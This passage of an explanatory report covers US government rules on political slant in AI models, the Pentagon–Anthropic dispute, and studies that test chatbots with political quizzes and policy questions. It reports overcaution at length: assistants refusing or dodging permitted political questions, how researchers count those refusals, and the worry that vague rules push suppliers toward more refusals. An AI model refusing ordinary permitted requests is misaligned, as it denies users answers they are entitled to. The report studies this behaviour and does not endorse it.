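GSA gave way on most of this. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, drops the ban on encoding partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model "respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. The order requires a model to be truthful *in responding* to such prompts, whereas the final clause requires the supplier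 to try to make it respond, which could be read as a duty to reduce over-refusal on factual questions. GSA may not have intended this change, and such a duty would not cover an official's request for a persuasive speech.

The clause still covers slant, since it lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that also appeared in the March draft. The word "unsolicited" at least separates opinions the assistant volunteers from those the user requested. In a later article, *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) noted that agencies can also still ask for documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though the list of principles has been removed. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause overrides any conflicting supplier terms, so suppliers cannot use their own terms to avoid it.

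### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, says the March draft's ban on refusals was "clearly written in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic". The timing is consistent with this, since GSA released the draft on 6 March, the day the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two limits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, describes them as contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its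 AI contracts.

In his AI strategy memo of that month, Hegseth treated ideology and limits on use as separate problems, and a model could have one without the other. He objected to models whose ideological tuning made their answers less truthful, and ordered objectivity benchmarks to help the department choose between products. He also objected to suppliers' policies that might restrict lawful military uses, and the contract language was meant to remedy those.

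Public use of "woke" was less careful. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump called it a "woke" company in a social media post and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In this dispute "woke" described the company's views on what the military should do with its product, since neither of Anthropic's two conditions concerned how Claude answers political questions. A company could set or omit such conditions whether or not its assistant had a political slant.

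Later purchases support that reading only weakly. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July 2026, after the deadline for agencies to write the neutrality principles into their purchasing policies. The orders suggest that officials did not think Claude too slanted to buy, but they don't show that anyone at the commission tested it.

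On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts, which reached opposite results on different measures:

| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
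|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Risk designation under a law protecting the defence industrial base; Hegseth's directive for a boycott of Anthropic by military contractors | Risk designation and exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Struck down both | Upheld, by two votes to one |

In the district court, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government's stated security concerns were not sincere. FedScoop reported that she based this partly on the government's own use of Mythos, another Anthropic model. News outlets had reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it.

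The appeals court was more deferential. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused to lift its two limits on use, and did not accept that the designation punished Anthropic for its opinions about safety. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

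That passage conflates a model's refusals with a supplier's contract terms. Hegseth's memo had distinguished both from slant, but not from each other. A model that stops in the middle of an operation is refusing, whereas Anthropic's prohibitions were promises by the customer, which don't themselves stop the model from working. The majority's worry is still partly justified, because a supplier could enforce its terms by training the model to refuse or by cutting off access. But that worry is about reliability, not whether Claude favours one party, and the Pentagon could address it by testing the model or securing guarantees of access.

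On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

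*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes separate Pentagon guidance on slant. In a memo of 20 October, John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, told the armed services that they must comply with Trump's order and Vought's memo. He attached three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, wording for requests to suppliers, and wording for contracts. Officials may adapt them to the risk of each purchase. Like Vought, Tenaglia relied mainly on documents from suppliers. GSA's final clause, which had taken effect the day before, dropped most references to the same principles, so a company selling to both the Pentagon and GSA faces different wording for the same presidential order.

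### Missouri's inquiry

These federal rules all concern what the government buys. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, challenged assistants offered to the public. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records on how the companies shaped them.

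Bailey's evidence came from a conservative website that had asked six chatbots to rank presidents on antisemitism. The website reported that Microsoft's Copilot had declined to produce a ranking, but Bailey still wrote to Microsoft asking it to explain a slanted answer. The evidence was also weak for the chatbots that did answer. Such a ranking depends on how one weighs speeches, appointments and foreign policy, so it is hard to call any particular order factually false, and one reply from each chatbot can't show a systematic tendency.

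### Free speech and vagueness

Bailey's approach raises the more serious free-speech problem, because he threatened to use the law against what companies' products tell the public. Trump's order relies on the government's freedom to choose what it buys. An agency that commissions a leaflet can decide what the leaflet says, and defenders of the order can argue that the same applies when an agency buys an assistant for its staff. The order presents the rule as a duty not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

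The strength of Senator Markey's objection to this use of purchasing power depends on whether the condition affects more than what the government buys. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may set the terms of a programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. The condition's defenders can point out that a supplier could satisfy an agency with a special system prompt and leave its public assistant alone, and Vought's memo lists customisable instructions among the features that agencies can ask about. But the order applies to how developers build a model, and companies usually sell one underlying model to everyone. If an agency objected to the training, the supplier would have to maintain a separate model for the government or change the answers that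 all its users get.

Vagueness is the other main complaint. In August, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups urged GSA to drop its "ill-defined" principles (EPIC 2026). The final clause did not fully satisfy the critics. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with its supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still left some.

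The defenders can reasonably cite *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), in which the Supreme Court accepted a vague "decency" standard for arts grants, reasoning that imprecision matters less when the government is paying for something than when it is punishing someone. Trump also told the budget office to avoid "over-prescription" and let suppliers comply in different ways. A precise rule might be worse for free speech, since the obvious way to define "neutral" precisely is for officials to list the acceptable answers on topics such as abortion and immigration.

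Under the final clause, the government can still run its own tests, which may cover any factors it chooses, and can suspend a model "at any time". A supplier that can't predict which answers will count as ideological can easily protect itself by having the assistant decline more political questions. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the removal of most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording with "Hallelujah", and told Will that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". If agencies enforce the duty to respond to factual questions, it would limit these refusals. Assistants could still refuse persuasive and opinion requests, the kind that started the argument over the Trump poem.

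## Questionnaire tests and what they do with refusals

Outside researchers who test assistants for political slant mostly use quizzes written for people. These are usually forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers. The scores are easy to compare across models, but the format doesn't account for a model that declines to pick. Researchers handle refusals differently, and their choice can change the result.

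### How a model takes the Political Compass

The Political Compass, an online quiz available since 2001, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left (negative) to the economic right and the other from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian.

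A researcher usually sends each statement with the four options and an instruction to choose one, and starts a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A program then matches each reply to one of the options. Because replies vary, most researchers repeat the quiz several times and average the results.

The website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers and working out what each answer was worth. Of the statements, 18 affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. A few missing or unstable answers can therefore noticeably shift a model's economic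 position.

Debevc and colleagues scored models on the probabilities they gave to each answer, not on written replies. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The researchers took the probabilities of the four answer labels and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If "agree" gets 60% and "disagree" 40%, the score for that statement is a 60:40 mixture of the two. This method removes the chance variation in individual replies, but it cannot record a refusal. A model that would almost always have declined to answer still gets a score, based on whatever small probability remained for the four labels.

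### Rozado's eleven tests

The largest early study, Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), used ordinary replies from 24 assistants, each of which took 11 political tests ten times. On the Political Compass, the assistants averaged −3.69 on the economic axis (left-wing) and −4.19 on the social axis (libertarian). They also scored left of centre on most of the other tests. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrists, and Rozado could not explain why.

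When a reply did not match a listed answer, Rozado asked again, up to ten times. If that failed, which happened only 105 times in 96,240 questions, the answer stayed blank, except on three tests that required a complete set, where Rozado filled the gap at random. The answer sheets were therefore nearly complete, but they don't show how often the models declined before giving a valid answer. On average, 11% of replies were invalid, compared with 33% for GPT-4 and 31% for Claude Instant, mostly because of replies from those two disclaiming any political preferences.

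Rozado also tested five models that had not been through post-training. They scored near the centre, but 42% of their replies were invalid, and random answers gave much the same scores. Rozado therefore called this part of the study inconclusive, so it does not establish that the slant comes from post-training. A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), found the same pattern on three tests and raised the same doubt about incoherent replies.

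A score near zero is ambiguous even when the replies make sense. It can come from moderate answers throughout, or from a mix of strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing answers.

### The Brookings study

In 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reused Rozado's wording to see whether chatbots had moved right under the Trump administration. Their study, *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, covers five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama) and two aimed at conservatives (Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's social network Truth Social).

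The researchers used the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, which has 16 questions and sorts people into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each chatbot each question in three separate new chats and kept the most frequent answer, or the middle one if all three differed. If a chatbot declined, they told it up to five times to answer with one of the options.

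Most chatbots answered after one or two of these nudges. The mainstream ones that answered still leaned left, and only Grok's answers had shifted noticeably since Rozado's tests. This is some evidence against the fear that companies had tilted their assistants to please the government, but it is limited because a company could change how its assistant writes about the news without changing its quiz answers.

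Gemini kept declining to answer both quizzes, so the study has no political placement for it. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered and added context about the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often declined despite several nudges. When it did pick an option, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted, but such picks count towards a quiz score as much as any other answer.

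Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, a shift Brookings attributed mainly to retuning by xAI, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". The two tests may not measure the same thing, since the Pew quiz is much shorter and includes direct questions about the American parties.

Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both axes of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz put it in the "faith and flag" group. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the other chatbots gave both parties 50 or did not answer. But Arya's answers differed between runs on 42.5% of the 80 questions, and it sometimes garbled the answer options, as in "agreeStrongly". Keeping only the most frequent answer hides this instability, as the researchers acknowledge. Arya's score is therefore a fair summary of its general direction but a poor guide to its answer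 on a given question.

Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and many of the citations had little to do with the question. Yet it scored left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the "outsider left" group. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search service, and Brookings found little sign that Truth Social had adjusted Perplexity's answers. Truth Search responded to two Political Compass statements in only one of the three runs, and the researchers used that single answer for each.

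### What four refusals can do to a score

Suppose a quiz has ten questions, each scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right). A model answers six of them at −1 and declines the other four. Its score depends on what the researcher does next:

| Treatment of the four refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −6 ÷ 6 | −1.0 |
| Count them as neutral | −6 ÷ 10 | −0.6 |
| Nudge the model, which then answers all four at +1 | (−6 + 4) ÷ 10 | −0.2 |

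The model's first replies are the same in every row, but the different treatments of refusals make the first score five times the last. Dropping the refusals assumes that the model would have answered those questions like the others. Counting them as neutral assumes that declining to answer is the same as holding a moderate view. Nudging replaces each refusal with an answer that a user who asked only once would not have received. It could also have produced different answers, with four at −2 giving a score of −1.4 and four at +2 giving +0.2. Because of the refusals, the test therefore can't establish which side of the centre the model is on.

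Researchers use all three treatments. Rozado and Brookings nudged models to answer. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), dropped missing answers, which made little difference because only nine of 3,720 were missing, eight of them due to technical failures. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* excluded the models that refused most, then counted the remaining missing questionnaire answers as neutral.

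The same Swiss study also asked models to vote on 48 national referendums, in each of Switzerland's four languages. When the questions came in Romansh with a short summary of each proposal, Mistral's model declined 42% of them and voted yes on 82% of the rest. Counting the refusals as no votes would cut its yes share to about 48%. In German, where refusals weren't a problem, it voted yes only 17% of the time. The language evidently affected the model's votes, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one counts the refusals.

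A model's refusal rate can change with how much background text it is given. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 98% of the German referendum questions when it had only the short summary, but 13% when it had the full official booklet with the arguments for and against. Grok, by contrast, refused more often in French and German when it had more text.

Researchers can also put bounds on the result, as Timoneda did in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which compares how models answer survey questions for users with liberal and conservative biographies. The paper first restricts the comparison to questions that a model answered in every version, then calculates worst-case ranges for the answers still missing. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Large had no missing answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept only 77.7% of its matched answers, so its result depends much more on assumptions about the missing ones. The matched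 comparison left the estimated effect of ideology largely unchanged, but it can't show how the model would have answered the questions it declined.

### Forced answers and changed wording

Even a complete set of answers may be a poor guide to how a model ordinarily behaves. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which had instructed the model to choose an option. In January 2024 they gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Three of the four GPT models never made a valid choice, and even the most compliant model, from Mistral, did so for only 75.8% of the statements. They argued that if a model takes a side only when told to, its choice is weak evidence of its normal behaviour.

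They also read 100 of the replies that did not fit the quiz. In 95% of them the model said it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals. The model gave arguments for both sides in 63% and for one side in 22%. Most of these replies would count as refusals under Timoneda's broad definition, but almost none would under a strict one. The one-sided replies may well be slanted, but they don't count toward the quiz score.

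The results also depended on how the researchers pressed the models to answer. They tried plain instructions such as "Only answer with the label", then added threats, such as a warning that the user would otherwise lose a job. The GPT-4 models still gave hardly any valid answers. Meta's Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. A study that uses only one of these prompts will therefore exclude some models because of its wording.

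Small changes in wording also shifted the scores of models that did answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance the Political Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Finally, they asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when choosing from the list but mostly disagreed with them when writing, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing, which suggests that the format itself affected how likely they were to agree, whatever the statement's politics. About two thirds of the changes on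 economic statements were towards the right, so the quiz may have exaggerated how far left these two models were.

Rozado accepted that forced choice is a limitation, but objected to the comparison with a spinning arrow because the results kept leaning the same way. In Rozado's tests, a model's scores typically varied by about 8% between retakes, even though the wording around each question changed at random.

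The two sets of results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for a whole quiz, so its effect built up over 62 statements, whereas Rozado changed the wording from question to question, which would tend to cancel such effects out. In the tests by Röttger and colleagues, rewording changed how far left the two models appeared, but both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time.

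### Three hundred versions of the same quiz

Debevc and colleagues examined the problem of wording in September 2026. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with 300 versions of the Political Compass. The versions differed in language (14 in all), introduction, instructions, answer labels and option order, among other things. They then averaged the scores and measured how much each feature affected them.

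Averaging is necessary because the order of the answer options can affect the score. If "strongly disagree" comes first, a model that always picks the first option scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one. This score looks markedly authoritarian, even though the model's answers don't depend on the statements. Reversing the order reverses the effect, so averaging over both orders cancels it. A score that is still clearly away from zero after averaging probably reflects the content of the statements.

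The larger models still scored as left-wing and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved their scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the instructions or answer labels also shifted them. Debevc and colleagues conclude that "one pass through a political questionnaire is not enough".

They also resolved some of the ambiguity in scores near zero. For each model, they counted how often its most probable answer pointed towards the libertarian left, where guessing would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre on the Compass and exactly 50% on this count, so its central position reflects an inability to do the task rather than moderate opinions. The largest Gemma model reached about 70% on both axes, which is a real tendency, though roughly three answers in ten still pointed the other way.

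When the researchers let models write an answer in English before choosing an option, the scores shifted left. The shift was clear only for Qwen models in their reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 12 versions of the prompt per model matched exactly. Still, Röttger and colleagues had found that scores shifted right when they replaced the options with free writing. So no fixed correction would turn a quiz score into a prediction of what a model writes.

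### Votes in parliament

A quiz's results also depend on who wrote the questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, avoided this by using motions that parties had already voted on: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductory arguments from each motion, told the model to vote for or against what remained, and compared its votes with each party's. In the Spanish test, the model could also abstain, as members of the Spanish parliament can.

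This design has two advantages over the Political Compass. It covers thousands of decisions instead of 62 statements, and it compares a model with actual parties instead of a centre point that the quiz's creators chose. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. The overall pattern held after rewording, although smaller models changed some individual votes.

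The placement is less extreme than "left-libertarian" suggests. Using expert ratings of the parties, Chen and colleagues placed the models on the Dutch economic centre-left, near the social democrats and social liberals. On social and cultural questions, the models were well away from those parties and closer to moderate or mildly traditional ones, such as the Christian Democrats.

The researchers also attributed the same motions to different parties. Most models were less likely to support a motion when it was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern consistently in all three countries. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the agreement scores, because the policy itself had not changed.

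Refusals hardly affected the results. Almost every model gave a valid vote nearly every time, and the highest rate of invalid replies was 14.92%, from a small Mistral model on the Dutch motions. But the models were old or small by 2026 standards, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the instruction forced a choice. A habit of saying yes can also look like ideology on this kind of benchmark, because a model that supports nearly everything will resemble a party that supports most motions.

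The Swiss referendums show that this is a practical concern. Eight leading models tended to agree most with the left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed more with the centre and centre-right on the referendums. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91% of the progressive ones and 94% of the conservative ones. That looks like caution about change, and because Swiss left-wing parties recommend change more often, a cautious model will seem less left-wing.

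Chen and colleagues found a left lean on real votes, but the Swiss study did not, so making the questions concrete does not settle whether models lean left. The studies used different models and countries, and the Swiss one also switched from four possible answers to two. The Swiss result is a good reason not to use a questionnaire score to predict how a model would judge a particular law.

### How much of the lean survives

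The left-of-centre average has survived more attempts to remove it than any other finding from these tests. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents the Political Compass options in both orders, uses the official scoring, and still finds its unmodified model firmly in the left-libertarian quarter. Levy Yeyati and colleagues changed the language and got negative economic scores every time:

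| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Comparisons between models are much less reliable. GPT-3.5 scored to the left of Mistral Large in English but more than five points to its right in French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs among the five models, depending on the axis, though some of those models scored so close together that their order means little. When the researchers repeated the test with independent machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained, so faulty translation isn't the main explanation.

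A left-right score also misses many political disagreements. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international issues, using five methods of questioning. In 118 of the 216 pairings of model and issue, the model kept the same position under every method. Switching the language of the question was the most effective way to change a model's position, and in disputes between countries the models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. DeepSeek showed a consistent slant that "left" and "right" do not describe. It supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China, such as its treatment of the Uyghurs, while most of the other models opposed it.

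These averages cover only models that answer, and researchers can design a test that nearly all models will answer. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and limited replies to a few characters, and 99.8% of the planned answers were usable. Brookings used ordinary chat windows and got no score for Gemini. Someone who asks Gemini about its politics in such a window will probably get a refusal, and the average lean of the other models doesn't show how Gemini would write about immigration or taxes.

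## What assistants write about policy, and how readers judge it

A quiz records which option a model picks, but someone who asks an assistant about immigration or taxes usually gets a few paragraphs. Any slant lies in the arguments those paragraphs include, leave out or recommend. Some researchers have therefore had models write open-ended answers to policy questions, then had people or other models judge them.

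### What 10,007 Americans made of the answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released the main study with human judges in May 2025. They put 30 questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) quotes one question on whether the US should "enact additional tariffs on foreign goods or not" and another on whether the minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level".

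The researchers then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who compared them two at a time without being told which models wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations, or 18 per person. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explained that the researchers asked people which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then which direction the bias went. They averaged the responses to score each model, where zero means no slant and a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats.

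OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and readers saw its answers as left-leaning on 27 topics and unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and readers saw its answers as unslanted on 21 topics, left-leaning on six and right-leaning on three. On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. By company, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Musk's promises of neutrality. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

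Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder left-wing slant in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of the study, because people have little reason to complain that an answer favours their own side.

The rating options Grimmer described did not include one for refusals, so a reply that declined to take a position probably counted as unslanted rather than missing. This could make a cautious model seem less slanted than it is. Gemini kept declining both quizzes in the Brookings study, though that test was later and used a different format.

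Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a remedy, a short instruction to be neutral. Without it, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged that answer left-leaning. With the instruction, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded there was no widespread consensus. Across the study, the instructed answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", and readers found them less slanted, better and more trustworthy. According to Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, whose interest in using the models again also rose modestly.

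Developers can therefore remove some of the slant that readers notice by adding an instruction that takes a minute to write, but the underlying tendency may remain. An answer full of words like "complex" could still put one side's best argument next to the other side's weakest, and a reader who doesn't know the other side's stronger argument couldn't tell.

The researchers repeated the ratings with models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that all the major models except Gemini still leaned noticeably left, and that readers now rated Grok the furthest left. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass in the same year. Both results can be right, because the Political Compass scores the options Grok picks on a quiz, while the readers judged its paragraphs without knowing that Grok had written them.

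### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post published a similar test of six newer models, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. The Post did not ask readers for their impressions. It classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

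| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer healthcare system and higher taxes on the wealthy, and gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time and never presented only the right-leaning side. Grok produced more right-leaning answers than any other model but still leaned left on average. On trans rights, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's. The Decoder suspects that xAI intervened deliberately. That is plausible, but a match on one topic is weak evidence.

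Arya's result is odd, because Brookings had found it the most conservative chatbot on both axes of the Political Compass. Gab may have changed the model since then, or the instructions that make Arya choose conservative options on a quiz may have less effect on the arguments it writes.

These figures do not list refusals separately. The published shares for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini add up to 100%, so either these models refused nothing or the Post counted their refusals in one of the three categories. A reply that surveys the arguments without choosing between them counts as giving both sides, but under Timoneda's broad definition it is a refusal if the user wanted a position. Readers can therefore see Gemini's 93% as either balance or evasion.

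### How far the result depends on the instructions

The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, reran the questions on two of the models and relaxed the conditions one after another. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at every step:

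| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| As above, leaving out "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun came close to the original figures (38.0% for Claude) when it used the Post's instructions unchanged. The word limit had a large effect, and part of the remaining effect may come from an instruction not to give "the essay" a title. An essay usually argues for something, so the word "essay" may have prompted the models to take a side, though the differences between the individual instructions were within the margin of error.

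The last row shows a rerun that kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded questions for which few Republicans hold the Post's "right-leaning" answer, such as whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The filter is reasonable, since opposition to wars of conquest isn't specific to Democrats.

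The word limit is a weaker objection because it does not explain the direction of the answers. With room for little more than one argument, GPT-5.5 could have given the right's as often as the left's, but it almost never gave the right's. Balance was also possible within the limit, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time. Users rarely ask for 30-word answers, however, so 80% is a poor estimate of what they get from GPT-5.5. The Post's test is best read as measuring which arguments a model puts first when space is short, and the rerun as measuring longer answers closer to ordinary use.

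Some of the longer answers also favored one side. The rerun included a second round of scoring, which checked whether answers that mentioned both sides still preferred one of them. On the questions that passed the filter, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of these preferences were mild, and only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left-wing positions. A comment under the post gives the hypothetical example of a model that always presents both sides' arguments but always picks the left-wing policy when asked to choose, which the Post's method would class as perfectly balanced.

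Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the rerun, so they graded answers from the same companies' older products. The OpenAI grader matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases, but those labels record which arguments an answer contains, and that is easier to judge than a mild preference. Some models are poor at the harder task. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the rerun's graders made the same error, the 72.6% figure is too high.

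### Slant in writing tasks

People also ask assistants to write things for them, often without saying which side to take. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench*, a test based on real requests of this kind. From 1.77 million opening messages that users had sent to chatbots, they extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", with the users' odd phrasing and misspellings left in. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Combining every issue, wording and template gives 212 × 3 × 3,916, or about 2.49 million prompts.

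They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models that were current in November 2024. A grader model placed each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", or in a separate class for refusals. If at least half of a model's texts on an issue shared a position on the scale, the researchers counted that position as the model's stance.

When prompts were worded neutrally, every model had a stance on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212, and 111 of those stances were positive or negative rather than neutral. Some are uncontroversial, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. GPT-4o mini was consistently neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, even though a request such as "a blog about gender-inclusive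 language" doesn't specify a side.

Refusals had almost no effect on these results. With neutral wording, only one model usually refused, and only on one issue. Models mostly refused requests for something positive on between 5 and 24 issues, compared with at most four for something negative. This imbalance between praise and criticism does not by itself favour a party. The hateful issues probably explain much of it, since an assistant has better reasons to decline a poem praising racism than one against it.

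When users did specify a side, the models usually complied. GPT-4o mini wrote consistently positive texts for 167 issues and consistently negative ones for 197, though it often added an unrequested point for the other side. The more positive its texts on an issue were under neutral wording, the fewer wholly negative ones it wrote when asked for them (a correlation of −0.65). Someone who wants an essay against a policy the model writes about positively by default may therefore get a more hedged essay than someone who wants one in favour. A count of refusals would miss this slant because it is in the answers given, as with assistant C in the first section.

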